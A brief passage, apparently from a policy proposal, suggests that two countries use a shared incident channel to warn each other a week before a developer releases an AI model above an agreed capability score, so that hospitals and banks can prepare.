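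As a smaller first step, each side could agree to use the incident channel to tell the other when one of its developers is about to publish a model above the agreed score. A week's notice would give hospitals and banks in both countries time to prepare, though it would not stop the release.
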